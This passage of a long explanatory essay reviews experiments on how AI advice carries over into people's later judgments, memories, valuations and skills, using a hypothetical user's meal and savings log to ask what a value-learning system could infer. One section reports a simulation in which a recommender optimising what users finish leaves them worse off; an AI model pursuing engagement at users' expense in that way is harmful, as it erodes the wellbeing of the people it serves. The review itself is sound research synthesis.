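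Fifty new participants first did the task alone and called 49.9% of the sets sad. Then, for each of 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot found that, before seeing the network's answer, people called 50.7% of the sets sad in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. They could not have been copying, since they had not yet seen the network's answer for that set. They had come to see faces, or at least to report them, more as the network did.

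People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no significant shift, partly because those answers were less biased than the network's. The source's label also mattered. When the researchers presented the network as another person, the share of sad answers reached only 55.3% in the last block.

Advice can also leave people better at a task. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were drifting to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's estimate. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own average bias from 0.6 points to 2.7. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both changes are carryover, and researchers can call one a distortion and the other an improvement only because they know the true percentage. If two years of good recipes taught Ruth what she enjoys, her log would differ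 from her original preference, just as it would if the assistant had misled her.

The AI was still in use throughout these tasks, so they show how past advice affects the next answer but not how long the effect lasts once the advice ends. Another experiment comes closer to taking the AI away. One hundred people picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, then did so again after some of them had seen pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the generated pictures, far above their share of the profession in the United States or Britain. People who saw these pictures chose White men more often than before, while those who saw abstract patterns instead did not.

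Participants were poor judges of their own susceptibility. In the dots experiment, they reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot measured about the same influence from both. Vicente and Matute found a similar problem among students in 2026. The group that received no accuracy figure guessed that 22% of the AI's advice was wrong. This was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's guess, but the uninformed group still followed more of the bad advice than those groups did.

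### Forgetting whose idea it was

Asking Ruth, at the end of her week, to cross out the choices that began as the assistant's suggestions would require her to remember which ones those were. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of memory after about a week, a far longer delay than in the tissue experiments.

The researchers asked 184 people to think of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean. Participants had to take their ideas from a chatbot for half of the problems and worked alone on the rest. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot for half of them. About six days later, the researchers showed them these sentences mixed with some they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, participants said whether the idea had been their own or had come with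 AI support.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Named the idea's source correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

Accuracy in the last row is below the 50% expected from guessing. When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as theirs. They were probably judging by style. More than half said that tone, grammar or length had sometimes helped them decide, and those cues mislead when the participant wrote the words but the chatbot supplied the idea. The researchers could not have used confidence to identify the mistakes. People rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 for these ideas, and they were no more confident when right than when wrong.

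Ruth's cooking resembles that last row. She takes a recipe from the assistant, swaps the coriander for parsley, adds more chilli and makes it every few weeks. If she remembers recipes the way these people remembered ideas, she would cross out the dishes she copied exactly and keep the ones she adapted, which are also the most likely to have become part of how she cooks.

Zindulka and colleagues measured memory and did not test whether people later acted on the ideas they had wrongly claimed as their own. Forgetting where an idea came from may not affect what a person does. But the study is evidence against using people's recollections to clean up a log.

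### When people know the AI is learning from them

The system will learn from what Ruth does during her week without the assistant. If she knows this, she may choose partly based on what she wants it to learn. This problem would arise even if the assistant had never influenced her.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. According to a WashU news article, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants and the sums were between $1 and $6. Participants who learned that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals held out for fair splits more often than the others did, even though this cost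 them money. They did so whether or not they could benefit directly. Treiman, Ho and Kool had also asked, in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, whether people would change their behaviour when training the AI brought them no benefit.

The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to behave differently. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. That is plausible, but the behaviour could also have persisted because participants had changed their view of what counts as fair, or because they doubted that the training had really stopped.

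Suppose Ruth would like to eat more vegetables than she usually feels like eating. She knows the assistant gives extra weight to this week's choices, so she buys aubergines to influence its later suggestions. The log then reflects what she wants the assistant to suggest, which may be a better guide to how it should treat her than her ordinary dinners. But it doesn't show what she would have chosen if nobody were learning from her choices. If the behaviour persists as it did in the ultimatum game, she won't return to her ordinary choices as soon as she is told on Sunday evening that logging has ended.

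A never-assisted group would not solve this. If its members also knew they were training a system, both groups might buy extra aubergines. Subtracting one group's figures from the other's would remove the shared part of the shift and give a reasonable estimate of the assistant's carryover, but the never-assisted group's choices would still be a distorted measure of the original preference.

Keeping the training secret is not much of an option either. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out in *Opting In?* that privacy rules increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and obtain consent. They tested the effect of disclosure in the same game by letting some people choose whether to take part in training and whether to read how the AI would use their data. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people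 who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, longer and brief explanations had similar effects.

This partly helps an unassisted week, since many users would probably click through the notice and carry on as usual. But the log would then mix records from people acting normally with records from people trying to teach the system. Comparing the two groups would not be straightforward, because people chose whether to read the notice, and those who did may have cared more about fairness to begin with.

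### From a few minutes of labels to two years of advice

The tissue experiments were short. In 2026, participants needed about 13 or 14 minutes for the whole task, including the instructions and the part without AI. The unassisted phase followed directly, with no washout period in which the carryover could fade. The results therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on the influence to expect in Ruth's case. She has had two years of advice instead of a few minutes, which could make the influence stronger, while a longer break could make it weaker. The experiments did not vary the length of either the use or the break.

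Participants also had no experience with the task, because the disease was made up. They had only a few practice samples to weigh against a new rule. Ruth has eaten dinner all her life, so her tastes may resist advice better than a rule she had just learned. But experience does not fully protect people. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which practising clinicians' own decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

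These tasks differ from an unassisted week mainly in that most of them had right answers. Vicente and Matute could count errors because each 40/60 sample had a correct label. The half-and-half samples come closer to a matter of taste, since nothing in the image favours either answer. On those samples, people who had previously had the AI's help favoured its category by 15 percentage points more than people who had never had it in the second experiment of 2023, and by 21 points more than people who had not yet had it in the third. But participants presumably still thought they were diagnosing a disease, and a guess about a diagnosis is not a preference. People have a reason to change a diagnosis they learn was wrong, but they may go on liking lentils even after learning that the liking came from an assistant.

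Games about money are closer to tests of preference, because people can reasonably disagree about what is fair. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes earlier experiments in which people first met an unfair algorithm in a game about dividing money. Afterwards, they were less willing to punish a human who behaved unfairly. No participants met a fair or neutral algorithm, so the change may have come from dealing with any machine, fair or not. The AI in that game and in the ultimatum game was also another player or a pupil, whereas Ruth's assistant has been an adviser at dinner for two years, recommending what she should want.

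## Experiments on anchors and on preferences changed by choosing

There is no correct amount to enjoy a comedy, so to find out whether advice changes what people like, researchers have to randomly assign people different advice and compare their answers. Gediminas Adomavicius and three colleagues did this with recommender ratings, the star scores that film and music services show as predictions of how much a user will enjoy something.

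In the first experiment of *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five stars. The researchers showed most of them a randomly assigned score of either 1.5 or 4.5, presented as a prediction of their own rating. People who saw the high score before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, those who saw the low score before it gave it 2.78, and those who saw no score gave it 3.22.

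The score had about the same effect when it appeared after the episode, just before people rated it (3.43 stars in the high group against 2.88 in the low group). It could not have changed how those people experienced the show, so the researchers think this kind of anchoring happens while a person is settling on an answer. Trust also mattered, because when the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap between the groups shrank to 0.25 stars and was not significant.

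In the second experiment, a working recommender made real predictions, which the researchers then raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. The three-star gap between raised and lowered predictions moved people's ratings by about half a star. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and each star added to the displayed prediction raised their own rating by 0.35 on average. Some people's ratings followed the alterations closely (a correlation of 0.87), while others' showed no relation or a weak negative one. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls it "very problematic" to correct anchored ratings afterwards by algorithm, probably because the effect differs so much between users and items.

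The same team found a similar effect on prices in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018). Participants named the most they would pay for digital songs after seeing random or altered star ratings. Each extra star raised that amount by 10 to 15%, according to Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015). The stars affected the amount even in an experiment where everyone had to listen to a sample of the song first. But existing tastes counted for more in that experiment, where a one-star difference in the system's unaltered prediction was associated with about four times as large a difference in price as a one-star difference in the displayed rating.

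A recommender learns from these ratings and prices. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, describe the result as contamination of the user's later inputs to the system. They found that showing predictions as graphics biased people less than showing them as numbers, but no display they tried removed the bias.

None of this shows that the effect would last through a week without the recommender. In the television experiments, people gave their ratings immediately after viewing. If a displayed score only affects the answer given at that moment, it should have little effect on Ruth's log, since she will see no scores that week. But someone who gave a show an extra half star might also later remember liking it, which the experiments did not test.

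*Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013) did include a delay, although its cues were friends' tastes and popularity instead of predicted ratings. Participants first said how likely they were to try unfamiliar musicians after seeing a cue such as the name of a close friend who liked the artist or the number of Facebook users who did. At least three days later (5.2 on average), 175 of them listened to some of the artists without the cues and rated them. The type of cue had a small but significant effect on participants' initial interest, but no significant effect on how much they liked the music.

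The researchers conclude that such cues lose their influence within days, but their evidence is weak. They had 4,458 ratings in the first phase and only 835 in the second. Average liking still ranged from 4.14 to 4.86 out of 10 depending on the cue, a slightly wider range than in the first phase, so the test could have missed a lasting effect as large as the original one. Every artist also came with some cue, so the study had no equivalent of a never-assisted group.

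### How long an anchor lasts

Psychologists have mostly used factual estimates to measure how long anchoring effects last. Thomas Mussweiler (2001) compared people who gave an estimate right after considering an anchor with people who gave it a week later, and found no apparent decay in the effect. Blankenship and colleagues (2008) also found an effect after a week, but a significantly smaller one.

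In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025) ran a larger test in Israel. They asked people whether the chance of a recession was above or below an anchor of 10% or 80%, then asked for their own estimate. They did the same with the average household's yearly donation to charity, using anchors of 120 and 12,000 shekels. Later, 895 of the participants answered again, this time without anchors.

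| Estimate | High-anchor group compared with low-anchor group, immediately | After 8.8 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a recession | 16.1 points higher | 4.7 points higher |
| Average household donation | 6.8 times as high | 2.1 times as high |

So about 30 to 40% of each effect remained (measuring the donations on a logarithmic scale, as the researchers did). If the effects had shrunk by a constant percentage each day, their half-lives would be five or six days, and the effects should have been at least a third smaller in people who returned after about eleven days than in people who returned after seven. The researchers found similar effects in both groups. Perhaps the fast-fading part had gone and a slower part remained, like the readings that level off at the wrong place. But the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers did not randomly assign the gaps.

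An estimate about the world can change what people choose, even though it is not a taste. In an earlier round of the same research, people also said how much of a 100,000-shekel prize they would give away. The figures imply that those who considered the 12,000-shekel anchor would have given about 60% more than those who considered 120. Ruth's assistant could influence her in the same way by mentioning what households like hers usually save.

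The closest evidence on valuations comes from Yoon and Fong (2019), who ran three experiments in which people had a financial reason to state honestly what they would pay. The effect of a random anchor shrank over time but was still present after eight weeks. In a second experiment, people were still affected a week later whether or not they had named a price straight after seeing the anchor. Those who had not named one had no earlier answer to stay consistent with, so a wish to be consistent cannot fully explain the effect.

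A four-day washout would probably be too short for anchors this durable, and even eight weeks might not be enough. These people had considered the number once, whereas Ruth has seen the suggestion of 80 euros every month for two years.

### Orderly choices from an arbitrary start

A set of experiments suggests that the choices in a contaminated log can still be consistent with one another, so checking for inconsistency may not reveal the contamination. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might have to buy it.

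Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better of two wines above the other. Their prices were sensible relative to one another, even though the overall level was arbitrary.

In another of the experiments, participants heard an unpleasant sound. One group considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and the other considered the same question for 50 cents. Both groups then named the lowest payments they would accept for listening to sounds of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer, and the gap between them remained as they heard more sounds.

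Other researchers have found smaller effects. *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023) describes the evidence on anchored valuations as mixed and lists three sets of experiments that found weak effects. In one of these, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with sounds and found a difference in the same direction, but it was smaller and not statistically significant. In another, Alevy, Landry and List (2015) studied buyers and sellers of sports cards. Anchors influenced some people who were new to the situation, but the researchers found no sign of an effect on experienced traders.

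By contrast, Yoon and colleagues argued in 2019 that the effect survives changes in procedure, setting and participants. *Anchoring in Economics* (2021), a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, pooled experiments on what people would pay or accept and found a moderate average effect. A random number therefore probably moves a typical valuation less than the original experiment with social security numbers suggested, but the effect looks real. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf also cite Sugden and colleagues, who found that plausible anchors have more influence than implausible ones. An assistant's suggestion is far more plausible than a social security number. It may also contain good advice, in which case moving towards it is not a mistake.

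Ruth's savings show why consistent choices are weak evidence of original preferences. Suppose the assistant suggested saving 80 euros a month, and on her own she now saves 80 in a normal month, 100 in a good one and 60 in a bad one. Had it suggested 160, she might save 160, 200 and 120. Either record suggests a careful person who saves more when she can afford to. Tests of consistency compare a person's choices with each other, so they can miss an anchor that shifts all of them together.

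Ruth's orderly choices could even make a value-learning system more confident, because they suggest a high α, the measure of reliability in the choice model that Evans and colleagues describe. The higher α is, the more each choice counts as evidence about her goals, so the system would be quite sure that she wants to save about 80 euros. To find out how much of that figure came from the assistant, researchers would have to compare her with people who received a different suggestion or none. Her original preference could differ from 80 euros even if, as some conclude from such results, people have no stored preferences.

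### Liking what one has chosen

Anchors come from outside a person, but choosing something may also make a person like it more. If so, every suggestion Ruth accepts could change her taste a little, even if she would have been just as happy with the alternative.

The classic test is the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956 with household appliances. A participant first rates a set of items. The researcher picks two that she rated about equally and lets her choose one to keep. She then rates everything again. Typically her rating of the chosen item rises and her rating of the rejected one falls. Psychologists call this widening gap the spread of alternatives. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. Giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by deciding that they didn't want it much.

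For about fifty years, most researchers read the spread, the wider gap between people's ratings of the chosen and rejected items after a choice, as proof that choosing changes preferences. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imperfect measures of liking, and a choice provides more information about which item the person liked better from the start.

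Suppose that 100 people each rate a dal and a risotto at 6 out of 10. Half of them would rate the dal 7 and the risotto 5 if their ratings were free of random error, and the other half would do the reverse. Everyone then picks the dish they like better. When they rate the dishes again, the errors average out, so the chosen dishes average 7 and the rejected dishes average 5. The ratings now differ by two points, although nobody's preferences have changed. If one person in five picks the wrong dish by accident, the gap is still 1.2 points.

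Chen and Risen checked this by having some people rate everything twice before choosing. Between the two ratings, the items these people later chose rose relative to the ones they later rejected, even though a choice cannot affect ratings that come before it.

The same error would be easy to make with Ruth's log. If she cooks many of the dishes she once accepted from the assistant, accepting them may have made her like them. But she may have accepted them because she already liked them, in which case there is no carryover to remove.

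Later experiments answer the objection in two ways. The first is to use people who choose after both ratings as a control group. Their spread contains only the statistical artefact, so any additional spread among people who choose between the two ratings must come from the choice. The second is to make the choice uninformative about existing preferences. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to read, and asked them to pick one. The screen showed meaningless symbols, so the picks could not reflect what anyone liked. After participants learned which destination they had supposedly chosen, they rated it higher than before. This did not happen when a computer made the choice for them.

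Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined about 40 studies whose designs avoid the artefact. On average, choosing changed ratings by around 0.4 standard deviations. This effect is smaller than many older experiments implied, but it would be hard to explain as a by-product of noisy ratings.

The change can also last. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), Sharot and colleagues had people rate holiday destinations, make hypothetical choices between them and rate them again, both immediately and two and a half to three years later. The effect was still there at the end, and again it appeared only for choices people had made themselves. If this holds for dinners, no practical washout would be long enough. However, the participants never went on the holidays as part of the study, whereas Ruth finds out every evening whether she enjoys the dinner she picked.

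### Believing one has chosen

A choice can affect people even if they only believe they made it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues later found it among shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who detected no more than about a third of the swaps.

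The shoppers might simply have been mistaken about what was in the jar. Johansson and colleagues went further in 2014 by having people choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. People were more likely to pick a face they had originally rejected if the experimenters had led them to believe they had chosen it. Chen and Risen's objection is much weaker here because the swaps did not depend on any hidden liking for the rejected face.

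Strandberg and colleagues (2018) used a similar trick with political opinions, secretly changing some of the answers people had given on a survey. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. They still leaned towards the altered answers a week later, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to argue for the position. This suggests that an assistant that asks Ruth why she liked a recipe, to learn more about her, may be strengthening a preference that it partly created.

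Choice blindness also makes the memory errors that Zindulka and colleagues found look more serious. Their participants remembered some of a chatbot's ideas as their own. If Ruth similarly remembers an assistant's recipe as her own discovery, she might come to favour it for that reason. Nobody seems to have tested the memory error and the change in preference together.

### What thousands of accepted suggestions might do

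No experiment has given people thousands of suggestions over two years and then taken the assistant away. Any conclusion about Ruth's case is therefore an extrapolation from experiments with single choices, short sessions and mostly trivial stakes. Multiplying the effect of one choice by the number of suggestions she has accepted would be wrong, because each further choice may have less effect, and different suggestions may push her preferences in different directions.

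Displayed ratings might distort only the ratings a user gives, or they might also change her taste, and a calculation shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a recommender always displays one star more than the user's previous rating of a type of show, and each star by which the display exceeds her real liking adds 0.35 stars to her rating, as in the experiment with jokes. Her rating rises at first but levels off 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.54 stars, above her real liking, and the distortion ends when the displays stop. Now suppose that a tenth of the distortion in each round becomes part of her real liking, a share chosen only for illustration. Her taste then rises without limit by about a twentieth of a star per round, or a full star after roughly twenty rounds, and does not fall back when the recommender is turned off. The experiments with displayed ratings do not show whether the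 true share is a tenth or zero.

Repeated exposure could also change preferences, even when people make no choice. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) reviews the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them often. In one study it cites, people found a product's proportions more attractive the more often they had seen them.

Other evidence points to limits. People can accept advice without changing their minds. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins notes that people who agree with an AI may be starting from its answer and adjusting too little, or may be deferring to it unless they see a clear reason not to. If Ruth was only deferring when she accepted a lentil recipe, she may go back to her own ideas once there is nobody to defer to. The experienced card traders and some film ratings suggest that familiarity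 also protects people. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared people's guesses about how they would rate films with the ratings they later gave. Among 355 ratings made at least 30 days after the guess, the guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, against 0.44 for predictions by MovieLens, the film recommender they were using. Tastes that people can predict this well a month ahead probably don't come entirely from the last number they saw on a screen. However, a guess might itself act as an anchor, and these people were already using a recommender.

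How the assistant involves Ruth probably matters too. Sharot and colleagues found lasting effects only when people had made the choice themselves. An assistant that orders the groceries without asking might therefore change her tastes less than one that offers three good recipes and lets her pick, even though the second leaves her more in control. The three recipes would also tend to be close in appeal, like the pairs in a free-choice experiment.

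On this evidence, carryover probably varies across the choices in her log. It should be smallest for steak, which she has eaten since childhood, and larger for a lentil curry that was unfamiliar when she picked it from a list and that she has cooked many times since. It may well be largest for the 80 euros, because she had no firm idea of how much to save before the assistant named a figure, and she has little reason to question it in an ordinary month.

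## Lost skill and lost effort mistaken for changed preferences

Ruth eats toast on the Tuesday of her week without the assistant. She may have lost cooking skill, planning a meal may have come to feel like a chore, or she may now prefer toast to lentil curry, and the system logs the same dinner in all three cases.

### Enjoyment, effort and consistency

A slightly fuller version of the earlier choice model separates these explanations. The chance that Ruth cooks the curry is

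1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(v − c))),

where v is how much more she would enjoy the curry than the toast if somebody else made both, c is how much the extra effort seems to cost her, and β, as before, is how consistently she picks the better option.

Suppose that without any history of assistance v would be 1.5, c would be 0.5 and β would be 1. Ruth would then cook the curry 73% of the time. If two years of assistance have raised the felt effort, c, to 1.5, it cancels out her enjoyment, v, and the chance falls to 50%. A system that assumes c is still 0.5 can explain the fall only by lowering v to 0.5. It would then conclude that Ruth has lost two thirds of her liking for curry, when her liking hasn't changed.

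Lost skill can also make choices more erratic. If Ruth no longer remembers how long lentils take or how a recipe is likely to turn out, she will more often misjudge which dinner suits her. Suppose this halves β.

| Effect of assistance | True v | Chance of cooking the curry | v the system infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 73% | 1.5 |
| Felt cost rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Consistency falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 62% | 1.0 |

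If the assistant resumes the planning and this reduces the effort to zero, Ruth would choose the curry 82% of the time, but a system that mistakenly estimates v at 0.5 would predict 62%. It would offer her curry too rarely because she had found it hard to make without help.

A system could solve part of the problem by watching her make more kinds of dinner. For example, if a fish pie is usually more trouble than it's worth to her, with v − c at −1, she makes it 27% of the time. Halving her consistency would raise that to 38%, while adding one to the effort, c, would lower it to 12%. The system could therefore tell whether her choices had become more erratic or the pie had become more effort to make. But it could not tell a rise in effort from a fall in enjoyment, because the formula contains only the difference between them.

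A dislike of effort is a preference too, and Ruth really did want toast on Tuesday, so the 50% is the right figure for predicting what she will choose on her next Tuesday alone. But her original preference corresponds to the 73%, and a system that plans her meals needs to know v.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The same ambiguity underlies the general result mentioned earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her skill, forgetfulness and bias. Suppose an observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any log could provide. The observer still could not infer her reward function from this knowledge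 alone, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

At least three absurd accounts of Ruth's preferences fit every dinner she will ever eat. The first is that she always does what she wants most, so she wanted exactly the dinners she had. The second is that she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. The third is that she always does what she wants least.

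When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation, in which Ruth likes curry but is out of practice, also has to describe her skills and biases. Reversing both halves, so that she hates curry and plans backwards, gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support informally rather than prove.

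An observer therefore needs what *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) calls normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that do not come from observation. In the paper's everyday example, someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, and you assume that they are angry and that this is not a good thing. People make such assumptions about each other all the time without noticing.

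Gorman and Armstrong also simulated what can happen when a system serves behaviour instead of preferences. A video recommender that knew everything about its users and picked whatever they were most likely to finish got them to watch about 77% of its choices. One that picked what they would enjoy most got them to watch about 46%. But the first recommender scored about −2.4 and the second about +3 on a scale where zero means the user might as well have done something else. The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so the figures illustrate the danger but don't measure it.

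A system that learns Ruth's preferences from her week assumes that effort is as hard for her as it always was. Unlike most normative assumptions, this one can be partly tested. Gorman and Armstrong assume that anyone who knew both a person's behaviour and how far she departs from rational planning could deduce her preferences. Experiments on how AI use changes skill and effort provide a little of the missing information about those departures.

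### Solving and skipping problems once the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. A control group did all 15 problems without AI. Pay did not depend on the number of correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

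The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements. The third used reading comprehension questions, five with the AI and three without. The table shows the results for the final three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
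| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to ensure that everyone left could do basic fractions. But people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This rule and a simple attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with the AI, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members. In the worst case, where everyone dropped would have solved none of the final problems, both groups would have averaged roughly 55% and the gap would disappear.

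In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues first had everyone do three easy problems alone and dropped those who solved none, about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups had a similar interruption. The gap in solve rates was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the first one probably exaggerated the effect. The gap remained among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% after AI, 85% without it).

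Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so the two measures overlap. Of the problems they attempted, the former AI users in the second experiment got about 79% right and the control group about 83%. So extra skipping explains part of the gap and extra mistakes explain the rest. This split is rough, because people may have skipped problems they would have got wrong.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation, independent of ability. That seems too strong, since a person who expects to fail has less reason to try. Liu and colleagues also suggest that when an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people change their sense of how long a task should take, and working alone starts to feel harder. In the formula, this is a rise in c. But the experiments did not measure how hard the work felt, and people who had watched an AI do fractions might also have cared less about doing them, which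 would be a fall in v. Skipping is therefore ambiguous in the same way as Ruth's toast, because either change could explain it.

### Answers, hints and who asks for them

At the end of the second experiment, participants who had the AI reported how they had mainly used it.

| Main use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
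| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

The difference between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints is not necessarily causal, as Liu and colleagues warn, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it (third row) worked alone, just as the control group did, yet the share of final problems they solved was 12 percentage points higher. AI use can't explain that difference, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The groups had not differed significantly on the three easy problems, but such a short, easy test could have missed real differences in ability.

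A school trial comes closer to isolating the kind of help, because the researchers provided two assistants. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested both with nearly a thousand high school maths students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey, and the trial covered four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One assistant worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had instructions designed to protect learning, and gave hints without revealing the answer.

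During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the tutor version than with no AI. When the students later worked without AI, those who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who had used the tutor version scored about the same as those who had never had access. The tutor version's safeguards therefore largely prevented the harm, but neither version's gains during practice carried over.

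Students may not notice any of this. Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. If Ruth is similar, asking her whether she can still cook would not reliably correct the log.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) also studied what happens to skill after AI assistance. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) cite Shen and Tamkin's work, along with that of Bastani and Liu, as evidence that people can do worse without AI after using it in place of effortful problem-solving. Liu and colleagues count Shen and Tamkin's study among those with small samples.

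### A trial in which some of the gain survived

Cruces and colleagues found no such harm in a trial about as large as Liu's three experiments combined. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to study a short report about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria, and answer an email from a boss with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everybody answered questions about the case without AI, including one about the root cause of the problem.

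The assistant raised email scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more. On the later questions, neither group did worse than similar people who had not had the assistant. The less educated group still scored 0.17 standard deviations higher, while the difference for the more educated group was 0.07 and not statistically significant.

This result deserves as much weight as the harmful ones, but the study did not test whether participants could solve a new problem. Someone who had just read the assistant's diagnosis could repeat it a few minutes later. Participants improved only on the question about the root cause, not on the two multiple-choice questions. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the improvement learning. They estimate that 13% of the control group broke the rules and used AI, which would tend to shrink any measured difference,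 whether a gain or a harm.

An exploratory comparison within the AI group suggests that seeing a good answer was not enough to learn from it. Among people who asked the assistant for help with much of the task, fast and slow workers wrote equally good emails. On the later questions, however, the slower group scored 0.73 standard deviations above a reference group that had asked for little help and worked quickly, while the faster group scored only 0.07 above it. The slower workers may have learned more from the assistant, but the researchers did not randomly assign how long people spent, so the slower workers may instead have been more careful people.

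### Thinking aloud

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what people ask for. Participants used a chat assistant to solve a board-game puzzle, then solved similar puzzles alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move every time, so the quality of its advice varied little. The assistant would reveal the move to anyone who asked.

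In the first study, 139 people played Connect Four. Those who later did well alone had more often told the assistant what they were thinking, such as why a certain column looked promising. They also asked for solutions, but were more likely to include some of their own reasoning with the request. The study compared many kinds of message without a hypothesis fixed in advance, so the researchers retested the two most promising patterns with 111 people playing Othello.

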